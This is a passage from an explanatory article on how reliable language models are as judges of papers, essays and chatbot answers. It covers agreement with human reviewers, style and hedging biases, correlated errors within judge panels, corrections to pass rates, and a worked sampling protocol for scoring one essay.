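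When given only the paper and the review form, DeepSeek gave ratings that differed from a single reviewer's by 1.83 points on average, while two human reviewers of the same paper differed by 1.40. DeepSeek's leniency probably caused much of the extra disagreement. On presentation, which reviewers scored from 1 to 4, DeepSeek differed from a human reviewer by about as much as two human reviewers did from each other.

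### Fields and titles

A model whose overall severity has been corrected can still be too strict in one field and too lenient in another. Qin and colleagues rescaled the ratings of four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, so that their overall average and spread matched those of human reviewers. On papers about generative models and reinforcement learning, the models' average ratings then differed from the human ones by at most 0.11 points. On learning theory, all four models were still too strict, by 0.36 to 0.62 points. On the ethics of AI, they were too lenient and ranked the papers less well, though human reviewers also agreed less with each other in that field.

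The length of a paper's title predicted disagreement between models and people well. The researchers compared the third of papers with the longest titles with the third with the shortest, adjusting for other features of the papers and for SciBERT's predictions. Relative to the human ratings, the models rated the papers with long titles 0.74 to 0.91 points higher than those with short titles. This does not prove that a longer title would raise a model's score, because the researchers compared existing papers, whose titles may reflect their subject. The gap could also arise because human reviewers give papers with long titles lower ratings.

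### Accepted, rejected and outstanding papers

Model verdicts can also be compared with a conference's decisions instead of with ratings. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) used 300 papers on similar topics submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 100, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for oral presentations, its most prestigious category. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once.

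| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none clearly separated oral papers from posters. The rating scale is one possible reason. Reviewers could only give even numbers from 0 to 10, and the models never gave a 0 or a 10. An average of several human ratings can take many more values than a single model rating.

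The comparison also favours the human reviewers, because the conference based its decisions partly on their ratings. A model would score worse on this measure for giving high ratings to excellent work that the reviewers had missed.

It is uncertain how well the scores separate accepted from rejected papers, because the published test statistics do not fit 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers. They do fit 100 accepted and 50 rejected. If those were the sample sizes, an accepted paper scored higher than a rejected one 79% of the time for GPT-5.4, 75% for Claude and 69% for Gemini, counting ties as half. The figure for human ratings was 92%.

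### The same papers in a different style

A model can agree with reviewers partly because good papers are often well written. To measure the effect of style alone, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 write four versions of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. Two versions differed in features that linguists associate with native and non-native English, with no errors added. The other two differed in how confidently the claims were worded.

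Six models reviewed the papers, rating each from 1 to 10. To measure run-to-run noise, the researchers had each model review ten papers ten times each.

| Reviewer | Standard deviation between runs | Average, confident version | Average, hedged version | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
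| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0.49 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.85 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Every model preferred the confident versions. A paper counted as accepted if its rating was above 4.5. Gemma and Qwen changed almost no decisions, but only because they rated nearly every paper well above that threshold.

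Noise can hide a bias. Gemini's ratings of the confident and hedged versions of a paper differed by 1.23 points on average, regardless of which version scored higher. The average gap was nearly the same, 1.20 points, between the native and non-native versions, where Gemini had no consistent preference. A single pair of reviews is therefore almost no evidence of how Gemini responds to style. But over 504 papers, noise of this size gives the difference between the average ratings a standard error of only about 0.08 points, and Gemini's preference for confident writing was 0.22 points, nearly three times that.

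None of the six models clearly preferred native or non-native English in its overall ratings. However, Claude Sonnet accepted only the native or only the non-native version for 16% of the papers, and Gemini did so for 22%. The split between the two versions was almost even. These percentages combine run-to-run noise with the effects of wording in particular papers.

The finding that the models did not prefer native English is fairly convincing, because the researchers checked that the models could detect the difference. When told to give substantial weight to linguistic style, GPT-5.5 preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the other version. Under the ordinary instructions, four of the six models also gave the native versions slightly better marks for clarity, but did not change their overall ratings.

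The preference for confident writing is less clearly a mistake. Authors use phrases such as "appears to" to show how sure they are, so a reviewer who takes such phrases at face value should conclude that the evidence is weaker. The hedged versions had 13.6 of them per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers. The hedged versions also scored lowest of the four versions on an automated check of factual consistency, although their score rose when the researchers removed the hedges before checking.

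The comparison with the original papers suggests that models mostly penalise heavy hedging rather than reward confidence. All six models rated the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions above the originals. Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated the confident versions lower, perhaps partly because the rewriting had removed all references to appendices. Adding hedges to the confident versions also lowered the ratings from all three models used in that test.

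### Two human committees

Human reviewers also give different verdicts on the same paper. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending some submissions to two independent committees. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees reached different accept-or-reject decisions on 25.9% of these papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021.

If each committee accepts 25% of the papers, a disagreement rate of 23% means that each accepts 11.5% that the other rejects. A second committee would therefore replace 46% of the accepted papers. The overall disagreement rate is lower because both committees reject most submissions. Two committees choosing at random would disagree on 37.5% of the papers, so the human committees did considerably better than chance.

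Zhao and colleagues claim that model reviewers can be more consistent than this. They tested the stability of reviews from APRES, a system they built to revise papers and improve their predicted impact, using OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Each model reviewed the papers with a detailed rubric, then compared them in pairs, up to 20,000 times, to produce a ranking. The researchers counted the top 25% as accepted. They repeated the procedure with the same model and also compared different models.

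Disagreement was lowest within a model family. Between families, many pairs of models still disagreed less than the two human committees at NeurIPS, but some disagreed more than the random baseline. The committees consisted of different people, so pairs of different models are a fairer comparison than two runs of one model, which share the same training and preferences.

The procedure also removes sources of disagreement present in an ordinary model review. If the test used the full set of about 2,670 papers, each paper could appear in about 15 comparisons, which would average out much of the noise. The fixed acceptance rate cancels differences in how severe the models are. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 would disagree on at least 70% of the papers in Guo's smaller set.

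In a second comparison, one model seems to match human ratings more closely than a human reviewer does. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared each rating of a paper with the average of that paper's other human ratings. On a measure where 1 means identical ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 and a human reviewer scored 0.835. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored lower, at 0.811 and 0.791.

This measure uses only the size of the error, so a judge can score well by staying near the middle. Assuming normal distributions and four reviews per paper, the ICLR 2024 figures imply that a human reviewer would miss the average of the other three by about 1.1 points. A judge that gave every paper the same typical rating would miss by about 1.0, and so would score better than the reviewer. Claude Sonnet did more than repeat a typical rating, because its ratings put an accepted paper above a rejected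 one 71% of the time. But its lead on this measure does not show that it judges papers better than a human reviewer does.

### Student essays

The evidence on essays is mixed. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the correlations with human scores were around 0.5, but a study at an Italian university found almost no agreement between models and teachers. In that study, *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) had five models grade 67 essays from a master's course in psychology, each proposing a project to improve people's well-being. Teachers had already graded the essays for coherence, originality, feasibility and pertinence, with a maximum total of 30.

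Each model graded every essay three times with the same instructions. The averages, spreads and correlations in the table use the mean of the three runs, while the typical error is for a single run.

| Grader | Average total | Standard deviation of totals | Typical error | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 26.3 | 2.17 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.1 | 0.57 | 3.64 | 0.05 |
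| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 | 0.59 | 3.49 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 27.7 | 0.69 | 2.73 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek Prover v2 | 26.8 | 0.63 | 2.39 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 25.6 | 0.80 | 2.56 | −0.03 |

DeepSeek's average score was within half a point of the teachers', but its scores had no detectable relationship with theirs. Much like Judge C, each of the five models gave nearly all the essays similar grades. Three of them gave every essay full marks for pertinence. Giving all 67 essays the teachers' average would have produced a typical error of about 2.2 points, lower than any model's.

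Averaging three runs did not help, partly because the runs had little in common except their average grade. Claude's grades were too high by an average of 2.84, 2.82 and 2.75 points in the three runs, but its ranking of the essays was not stable. Gaggioli and colleagues measured the agreement between runs with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and about 0.33 when three rankings are unrelated. The highest W for the total grades was 0.42.

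A W of 0.42 implies an average rank correlation of 0.13 between two runs. The formula applied earlier to the Hong Kong grades gives a correlation of 0.31 between the average of three such runs and the average of another three, so the three-run averages were still mostly noise. More runs might have revealed a weak relationship with the teachers' grades, but the observed correlations give little reason to expect a strong one. Ties among the closely bunched grades may also have lowered W.

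The study can't show how much of the disagreement between models and teachers comes from the models' errors. Two teachers graded each essay, but nobody recorded which teacher gave which grade, so it is unknown how closely the teachers agreed with each other. Their grades were also bunched near the top of the scale, so small differences in grading could change the ranking. With 67 essays, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.12, so a true correlation of 0.2 would be easy to miss. The models are also old, and one of them, DeepSeek Prover, is designed for mathematical proofs.

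Gaggioli and colleagues note that their result is unusual. A 2025 review by Emirtekin covered 49 studies of automated assessment with language models, and most of those that measured agreement with people found it good or excellent. The Italian course may have been a hard case because its criteria depended on what the teachers had taught. It is difficult to judge from the essay alone whether a project is feasible or goes beyond the examples discussed in class. The range of quality also matters, since it is easier to agree on the order of essays when some are very weak.

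### Do critiques raise the same points?

A writer who asks for criticism may care more about the faults a review lists than about its score. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses identified in human and model reviews into 14 themes. Both kinds of review often mentioned limited experiments and theoretical gaps. Model reviews more often included requests for comparisons with competing methods, while human reviews more often mentioned computational cost.

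Checking whether two reviewers found the same faults requires matching their individual points about the same text. Similar themes are not enough, because two reviewers could each criticise the writing in half of the papers and never pick the same paper.

The measured overlap between two critiques depends on their length. If one list has 12 points and another has 27, like the typical lists from the two Opus versions in Guo's study, and they share eight, the longer list covers 67% of the shorter one, but the shorter list covers only 30% of the longer one. A model that lists every conceivable fault will repeat most of what a human reviewer wrote, along with much that the reviewer considered and dismissed.

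Any overlap between model and human reviews should be compared with how many points recur when the same model reviews the text again, and with how many points two human reviewers share. In a 2023 study by Liang and others, which Zhao and colleagues cite, model feedback overlapped with human reviews about as much as human reviews overlapped with each other. Overlap between humans is a useful baseline, but a low one if they share few points. The study also used a much older generation of models. Low overlap is not necessarily a defect, because reviewers can complement each other by noticing different faults.

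A paper's writing style affects what a model praises and criticises, as well as the score it gives. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had a language model label the favourable and unfavourable remarks in each review. Reviews of the confidently worded versions were more favourable about methodology, theory and contribution as well as presentation, although the research was the same. All six models also gave these versions better marks for soundness, significance and evidence. A model's criticism of a paper's method can therefore be partly a response to the paper's wording.

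### Do overall verdicts follow from the criteria?

Many users give a judge a list of criteria and expect the overall verdict to follow from them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, the benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot questions that Ayyagari also used. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers tried to predict that verdict from the five criterion scores:

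$$o = \beta_0 + \beta_1 f_1 + \beta_2 f_2 + \dots + \beta_5 f_5 + \varepsilon$$

Here $o$ is the overall verdict, each $f$ is the score on one criterion, each $\beta$ is that criterion's weight, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the criteria don't explain. A second version also allowed curved relationships and interactions between criteria. The table shows the share of variation in the verdicts that neither version explained.

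| Judge | Unexplained share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 52% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 71% to 90% |

The ranges cover different settings. Both QwQ and DeepSeek followed their criteria more closely when they reasoned before answering.

Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. The instructions told the judges to consider how much each criterion matters for each question, and correctness should count for more in a mathematics problem than in a request for a birthday poem. The formula uses the same weights for every question, so even a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would leave some variation unexplained. Unreadable replies also counted as ties, which may have added to the unexplained variation. These reasons seem unlikely to account for 90%.

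The criteria were also hard to tell apart, with rank correlations above 0.93 between the scores for most pairs. This could be a halo effect, but it could also arise because good answers tend to be good in several ways. If the scores moved together this closely within single comparisons, though, changing the criteria's weights could hardly change the verdict. That would rule out shifting weights, the most charitable explanation for the unexplained share.

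None of this is visible in Arena-Hard's final ranking. After Feuer and colleagues converted GPT-4o-mini's scores to Elo ratings, the criteria explained almost 100% of the variation. Each rating combines hundreds of verdicts, so a model that is better on the criteria usually ranks higher overall, even if many single verdicts do not follow from the criteria. A student graded on one essay, however, gets only one verdict. The experiment used four older judges and one set of criteria, so the percentages may not apply to newer models. The test is easy to repeat with any judge that scores criteria separately.

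### Opinions and contested claims

On contested questions, there may be no correct verdict for a model to match. Suppose five readers give an essay in favour of open borders a 2 and five give it an 8. A model that gives it a 5 matches the human average exactly but is three points away from every reader. A different group of readers could also have a different average, so anyone who claims that a model matches human opinion has to specify whose.

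Researchers can still test whether a judge is consistent without any correct answers to check against. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using 650 questions with six answers each. Every judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. The first measure was the share of pairs for which the two orders gave contradictory verdicts. The second was how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

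A ranking is inconsistent if a judge prefers essay A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen when the judge changes its standard from one pair to the next, for example by preferring A to B for style, B to C for evidence and C to A for originality. Feng and colleagues call this situational preference. Asking judges to write their own criteria first reduced contradictions between the two orders of presentation by 16.1% and ranking violations by 11.0%, which supports this explanation.

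Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best of the 13 general-purpose models in the study, still had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Human annotators did no better, contradicting themselves or one another on 33% of pairs for complex questions. About 6.5 of the 30 verdicts would have had to change to make their ranking consistent. If different people judged the two orders, part of this inconsistency reflects differences of opinion rather than carelessness.

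Across the 13 models, consistency correlated strongly with accuracy on two benchmarks with known answers (rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89), so it is a reasonable first test when no answer key exists. The relationship may not extend to opinions, though. A judge that understands the subject will be both consistent and accurate on questions with correct answers, but a judge of political essays can have no contradictions or ranking violations and still be slanted, because it always prefers the essay closest to its own view.

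An experimenter can look for such a slant by writing pairs of essays that argue equally well for opposite conclusions. If a model scores one side higher across many topics and runs, it probably favours that side. Matching the essays' strength is difficult, because people who disagree about a policy often disagree about which arguments for it are strong. One safeguard is to have supporters of both sides check the pairs first. Another is to use arguments with the same flaw, such as a conclusion drawn from a single anecdote, and check whether the model detects it equally often on both sides.

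The writer also has to ask about the quality of an argument separately from the truth of its conclusion. A reader can think an essay is well argued and still reject its thesis, and a single score out of ten doesn't show the difference. If the writer instead asks whether each premise supports the next step and whether the cited facts are accurate, parts of the verdict can be checked even when the conclusion is a matter of opinion. Asking several models shows how much their opinions differ, but a majority of models can't settle a question on which informed people disagree.

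## How many runs and models does a dependable verdict need?

In Yagubyan's experiment, the majority of 11 runs usually matched the majority of 50, but both majorities came from the same judge. If that judge undervalues an essay, the 50-run verdict will undervalue it too. A more accurate score requires judges that make different mistakes, and sometimes human scores as well.

### What averaging removes

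Suppose a judge model's score differs from the score a text deserves because of run-to-run noise and the model's bias, which combines its general severity with its tendency to overrate or underrate this particular text. On a ten-point scale, suppose the bias averages zero across models with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

The variances of independent errors add, so a single run with a bias of 0.8 points and noise of 0.5 points has an error variance of 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89. The square root, 0.94 points, is the typical error. Averaging five runs of the same judge divides the noise variance by five but does not change the bias. The variance becomes 0.64 + 0.05 = 0.69, and the typical error is still 0.83 points. Even unlimited runs would leave an error of 0.80 points.

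Averaging different judges reduces the bias as well, by an amount that depends on how similar their biases are. Let $k$ judges run once each, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two judges' biases. The variance of the summed biases has $k$ terms of 0.64, one for each judge, and $k(k-1)$ terms of $0.64r$, one for each ordered pair of judges. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average bias, and the noise adds its own share:

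$$\text{error}^2 = 0.64 \times \frac{1+(k-1)r}{k} + \frac{0.25}{k}$$

| Calls | Variance from bias | Variance from noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of one judge | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Five runs of one judge | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Five judges, independent biases | 0.128 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Five judges, biases correlated at 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

With a correlation of 0.4, adding more judges cannot bring the error below about 0.51 points, the square root of 0.4 × 0.64. But five correlated judges would have a smaller error than one judge run 30 times, which would have an error of 0.81.

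These numbers are invented, but studies of real judges have had similar results. Sunkavalli found that repeated calls made a judge's essay scores steadier but not more accurate. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), averaging scores from different models brought them closer to the reference than averaging repeated runs of one model.

Adding texts is no substitute for adding judges either. A judge that favours one student's style may overrate that student on all 20 essays in a portfolio. *Ask Which, Not How Good* applies this to benchmarks, where a judge may favour one AI system's answers throughout. With $n$ judges, the error from this favouritism has a variance of $\sigma_{sj}^2/n$, where $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance of the judges' biases for or against particular systems. This error does not depend on the number of questions, so a longer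 benchmark cannot reduce it.

### The effective number of judges

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as that of a correlated panel. If single verdicts have an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, a panel of $k$ judges has a variance of $\sigma^2[1+(k-1)\bar\rho]/k$. A panel of $k_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges has a variance of $\sigma^2/k_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

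$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

This correlation is between the judges' total errors, including noise. In the invented example, if the judges' biases correlate at 0.4, their single-run errors correlate at 0.4 × 0.64/0.89, or 0.29, so the five judges are worth about 2.3 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and a verdict counted as an error if it differed from the most common label. The average error correlation was 0.391, which gives

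$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

More judges of the same kind would add little, because the effective number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, but they chose the wrong label for 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts. Agreement among models may predict that a verdict won't change when challenged, but it is much weaker evidence that the verdict is right.

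The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 67.5% for the average judge and 71.8% for the best one. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. A panel is therefore useful mainly to someone who doesn't know which judge is best, and finding that out takes human labels. More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

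Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs that had divided the human annotators. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Panels of ten people, simulated by drawing from the 100 labels, had an effective number of 5.8 on the full set.

Choosing models from different developers did not make their errors independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated errors, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models correlated at 0.44. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. Using models from several developers is still sensible because judges may favor text from their own model family, which this sentence task could not reveal.

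Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors were less correlated among weaker judges. Their main panel of ten judges consisted of five small open-weight models, each run with two kinds of instructions. The judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, and their errors correlated at 0.206, making the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate on a subset of the same pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Although they came from three different developers, they were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

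A panel with a larger effective number can be less accurate. When the researchers combined six strong judges with five weak ones, the effective number rose to 3.83, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, versus 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. The effective number measures how much error cancels out, and the strong judges had less error to begin with.

Counting every vote as separate evidence can make a verdict look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 answer pairs, each pair with ten votes, and tested whether one side was significantly better. In one category, treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted as one observation. The gap between the two methods was 22 points in a second category and at most 2 points in two others.

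The correlation also leaves out any average error that all the judges share, because its calculation subtracts each judge's own average error. If every judge scores every essay two points too low, the correlation is unaffected, but the panel's score is still two points too low.

### A bias that voting cannot remove

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore measured a bias of this kind in models that judge feedback. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled all the feedback from six of the models, and about 7.5% of it was invalid because it was wrong or referred to code that didn't exist.

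Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This weakness is hard to see in overall accuracy because 92.5% of the feedback was valid. A judge that accepts everything would be right 92.5% of the time, compared with about 91% for a judge that accepts 96% of valid items and catches 25% of invalid ones.

A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Voting helps when each judge is usually right, but here most judges missed most of the invalid items. The vote would have caught even fewer if the judges had erred independently. If 14 independent judges each caught 25% of invalid items, at least half of them would flag a given invalid item only about 4% of the time.

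Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The veto works because a rejection from such lenient judges is more informative than an acceptance. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones is only 1.3 times as likely to accept a valid item as an invalid one (0.96/0.75), but over six times as likely to reject an invalid item as a valid one (0.25/0.04).

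All 14 judges missed the same quarter or so of the invalid items, so no voting rule could have caught everything. The researchers also needed human labels to find the best threshold, which was four. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and they judged feedback on code, so the rates may differ for newer models or for essays. But a writer who asks one model whether another model's criticism is fair is giving it a similar task, so a "yes" is weak evidence that the criticism is fair.

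### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

If human labels show how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, a user can correct the share of texts it passes. Let $\theta$ be the true share of valid texts, $q_1$ the share of valid texts that the judge accepts (its sensitivity), and $q_0$ the share of invalid texts that it rejects (its specificity). The judge accepts $q_1\theta$ of all texts correctly and $(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$ of them wrongly, so its observed pass rate is

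$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ leaves $p-(1-q_0) = (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta$, so the true share is

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. With $q_1 = 0.96$, $q_0 = 0.25$ and an observed pass rate of 90%, the true share is 0.15/0.21, or about 71%. Out of 1,000 texts, 714 would be valid and 286 invalid. The judge would accept 686 of the valid ones and 214 of the invalid ones, for a total of 900.

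Because the denominator is only 0.21, each percentage point in the observed pass rate moves the estimated share of valid texts by 1/0.21, or almost five points. An observed rate of 91% gives an estimate of 76%. This judge's expected pass rate ranges only from 75%, when every text is invalid, to 96%, when every text is valid, which makes it hard to tell good collections from bad ones. If half of the texts were invalid, the expected pass rate for the whole collection would still be 85.5%.

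The estimate depends just as heavily on the error rates. If the judge catches 20% of invalid texts instead of 25%, the same observed 90% gives an estimate of 62.5%, and if it catches 30%, the estimate is 77%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the same correction and requires that $q_0+q_1-1$ not be zero.

 At zero, the judge accepts valid and invalid texts equally often, so its pass rate carries no information about quality.

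Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to attach a margin of error. If the judge has assessed $n$ new texts, and people have labelled $m_1$ valid and $m_0$ invalid texts to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

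More judge calls on new texts shrink only the first term. With the Singapore rates and 100 human-labelled texts of each kind, the estimate of 71% has a 95% margin of about ±17 points, even if the judge assesses an unlimited number of new texts. The formula requires the labelled texts to be separate from the new ones, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states explicitly. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten texts of each kind first, then devoting the rest of the labelling to whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

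Comparing two writers is riskier, because a judge may not make mistakes at the same rate for both. Suppose 70% of each writer's texts are valid, but the judge catches 25% of writer A's invalid texts and only 15% of writer B's, because B's mistakes are subtler. The judge passes 89.7% of A's texts and 92.7% of B's. Correcting both rates with A's error rates gives 70% for A and 84% for B, which widens a false gap of 3 points to 14.

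Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, $q_0+q_1-1$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using one set of judge error rates for both models could reverse the comparison, so that the more accurate model appeared worse with high confidence.

An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human pass rate on the labelled texts and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the new and labelled texts. It was more stable in Fiedler's simulations, but it needs human labels for each writer. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when the new texts contain a different share of valid ones. This requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, which they did not in the biology example. Fiedler recommends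 measuring the error rates separately for each writer before sharing them across writers.

### Sampling models, wordings and personas

Ozzie Gooen has proposed a broader sampling method called opinion fuzzing. A user puts the same question to several models, in perhaps 4 to 20 wordings, and asks them to answer as different people, such as a domain expert, a sceptic or a generalist. The user then examines how the answers vary with each of these choices instead of only averaging them. In a more speculative version, another model plans the sampling, using the first 50 calls for a broad survey and most of the rest to follow up anything odd.

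Repeated calls cost little when the questions are short. Gooen estimates that 400 calls, each with about 500 words of input and 200 of output, would cost between $0.11 with DeepSeek V3.2 and $3.80 with Claude Opus 4.5. Essays cost more per call because they are longer. At the same Opus prices, 30 critiques of 500 words each on a 2,000-word essay would cost about a dollar, not counting any hidden reasoning the provider charges for.

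Gooen acknowledges that the method can't supply knowledge that all the models lack, so their answers may cluster tightly around a wrong one. Shared errors also make the models' answers less independent than they look. Simulated personas may not reproduce the ways real experts disagree, and Gooen wants that tested before personas become a core part of the method. It is also unclear what background research the models should receive before they answer.

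A model told to play a sceptic will probably give a lower score, so an average across personas depends on how many sceptics the user included. Personas are more useful for finding objections, which the writer can check against the text. Averaging is easier to justify in forecasting, Gooen's main example, because people can eventually check the forecasts against what happened.

Varying the wording reveals more about a score's reliability than varying the persona, but a few wordings give only a rough measure. In simulations in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, the middle 90% of dependability estimates from three wordings ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. For larger projects, Messing recommends a small pilot that varies the texts, wordings and judges to find the main source of variance. The user can then devote the remaining calls to that source. The result applies only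 to the wordings and judges in the pilot.

### Thirty calls for one essay

A writer with one essay can't test every source of variation, but 30 calls are enough to separate the main ones. The writer can submit the essay to three models from different developers, with two opposed claims about who wrote it, and run each combination five times, starting a new conversation each time.

1. Choose three strong models and record their exact versions. If a model wrote or edited the essay, avoid its relatives.
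2. Remove names and affiliations from the essay, and switch off stored memory.
3. Write one request that asks for a score from 1 to 10 with a short description of what the scores mean, and for the five most serious faults, each with the passage it concerns.
4. Make two copies of the request that differ in one sentence, "I wrote this" or "I did not write this".
5. Send each copy to each model five times, always in a fresh session, and keep every reply.

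The runs should use the writer's usual temperature, because a temperature of 0 can hide most of the variation between runs. Asking for exactly five faults may produce some weak ones, but it keeps the lists equally long, so a model that tends to list more faults doesn't dominate the count.

Here is an invented set of results:

| | "I wrote this" | "I did not write this" | Difference | Mean of ten runs |
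|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 8, 7, 8, 8, 8 (mean 7.8) | 7, 7, 8, 7, 7 (mean 7.2) | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Model Y | 6, 7, 6, 6, 6 (mean 6.2) | 5, 6, 6, 5, 6 (mean 5.6) | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Model Z | 7, 7, 7, 8, 7 (mean 7.2) | 7, 7, 6, 7, 8 (mean 7.0) | 0.2 | 7.1 |

Run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 0.52 points, pooled over six groups of five runs, so a change from 7 to 8 between two runs means very little.

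The difference between the two columns shows the framing effect. For a single model, the standard error of this difference is 0.52 × √(2/5), or 0.33, so none of the three differences is reliable on its own. Their average is 0.47 with a standard error of 0.19, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With this much noise, the design will usually detect an average framing effect of half a point, but an effect in only one model has to be nearly a full point to be detected as often. The test doesn't show which claim moved the score. In the feedback test on GPT-5.4-mini, denying authorship changed the comments little, so the "I did not write this" scores are probably closer to neutral. Fifteen more calls with no claim would check this.

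The differences between the models' means show how much the choice of judge matters. X and Y differ by 1.6 points, about seven standard errors, so more runs would not remove the difference. X and Z differ by only 0.4, which could be noise. Scoring a few other essays would help show whether Y gives low scores in general or only to this essay.

The overall mean is 6.8, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 8.9 if the three models are treated as a random sample of possible judges. Treating the 30 scores as independent would give a margin of only about 0.3 points, but they came from just three models. Even the wider interval doesn't account for any bias that all models share, so reporting each model's mean is less misleading than reporting 6.8.

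The critiques need a separate count. The writer groups faults that concern the same passage and make the same objection, then counts in how many of each model's ten runs they appear:

| Criticism | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion contradicts the second section | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| The essay needs more examples | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| A date is wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |

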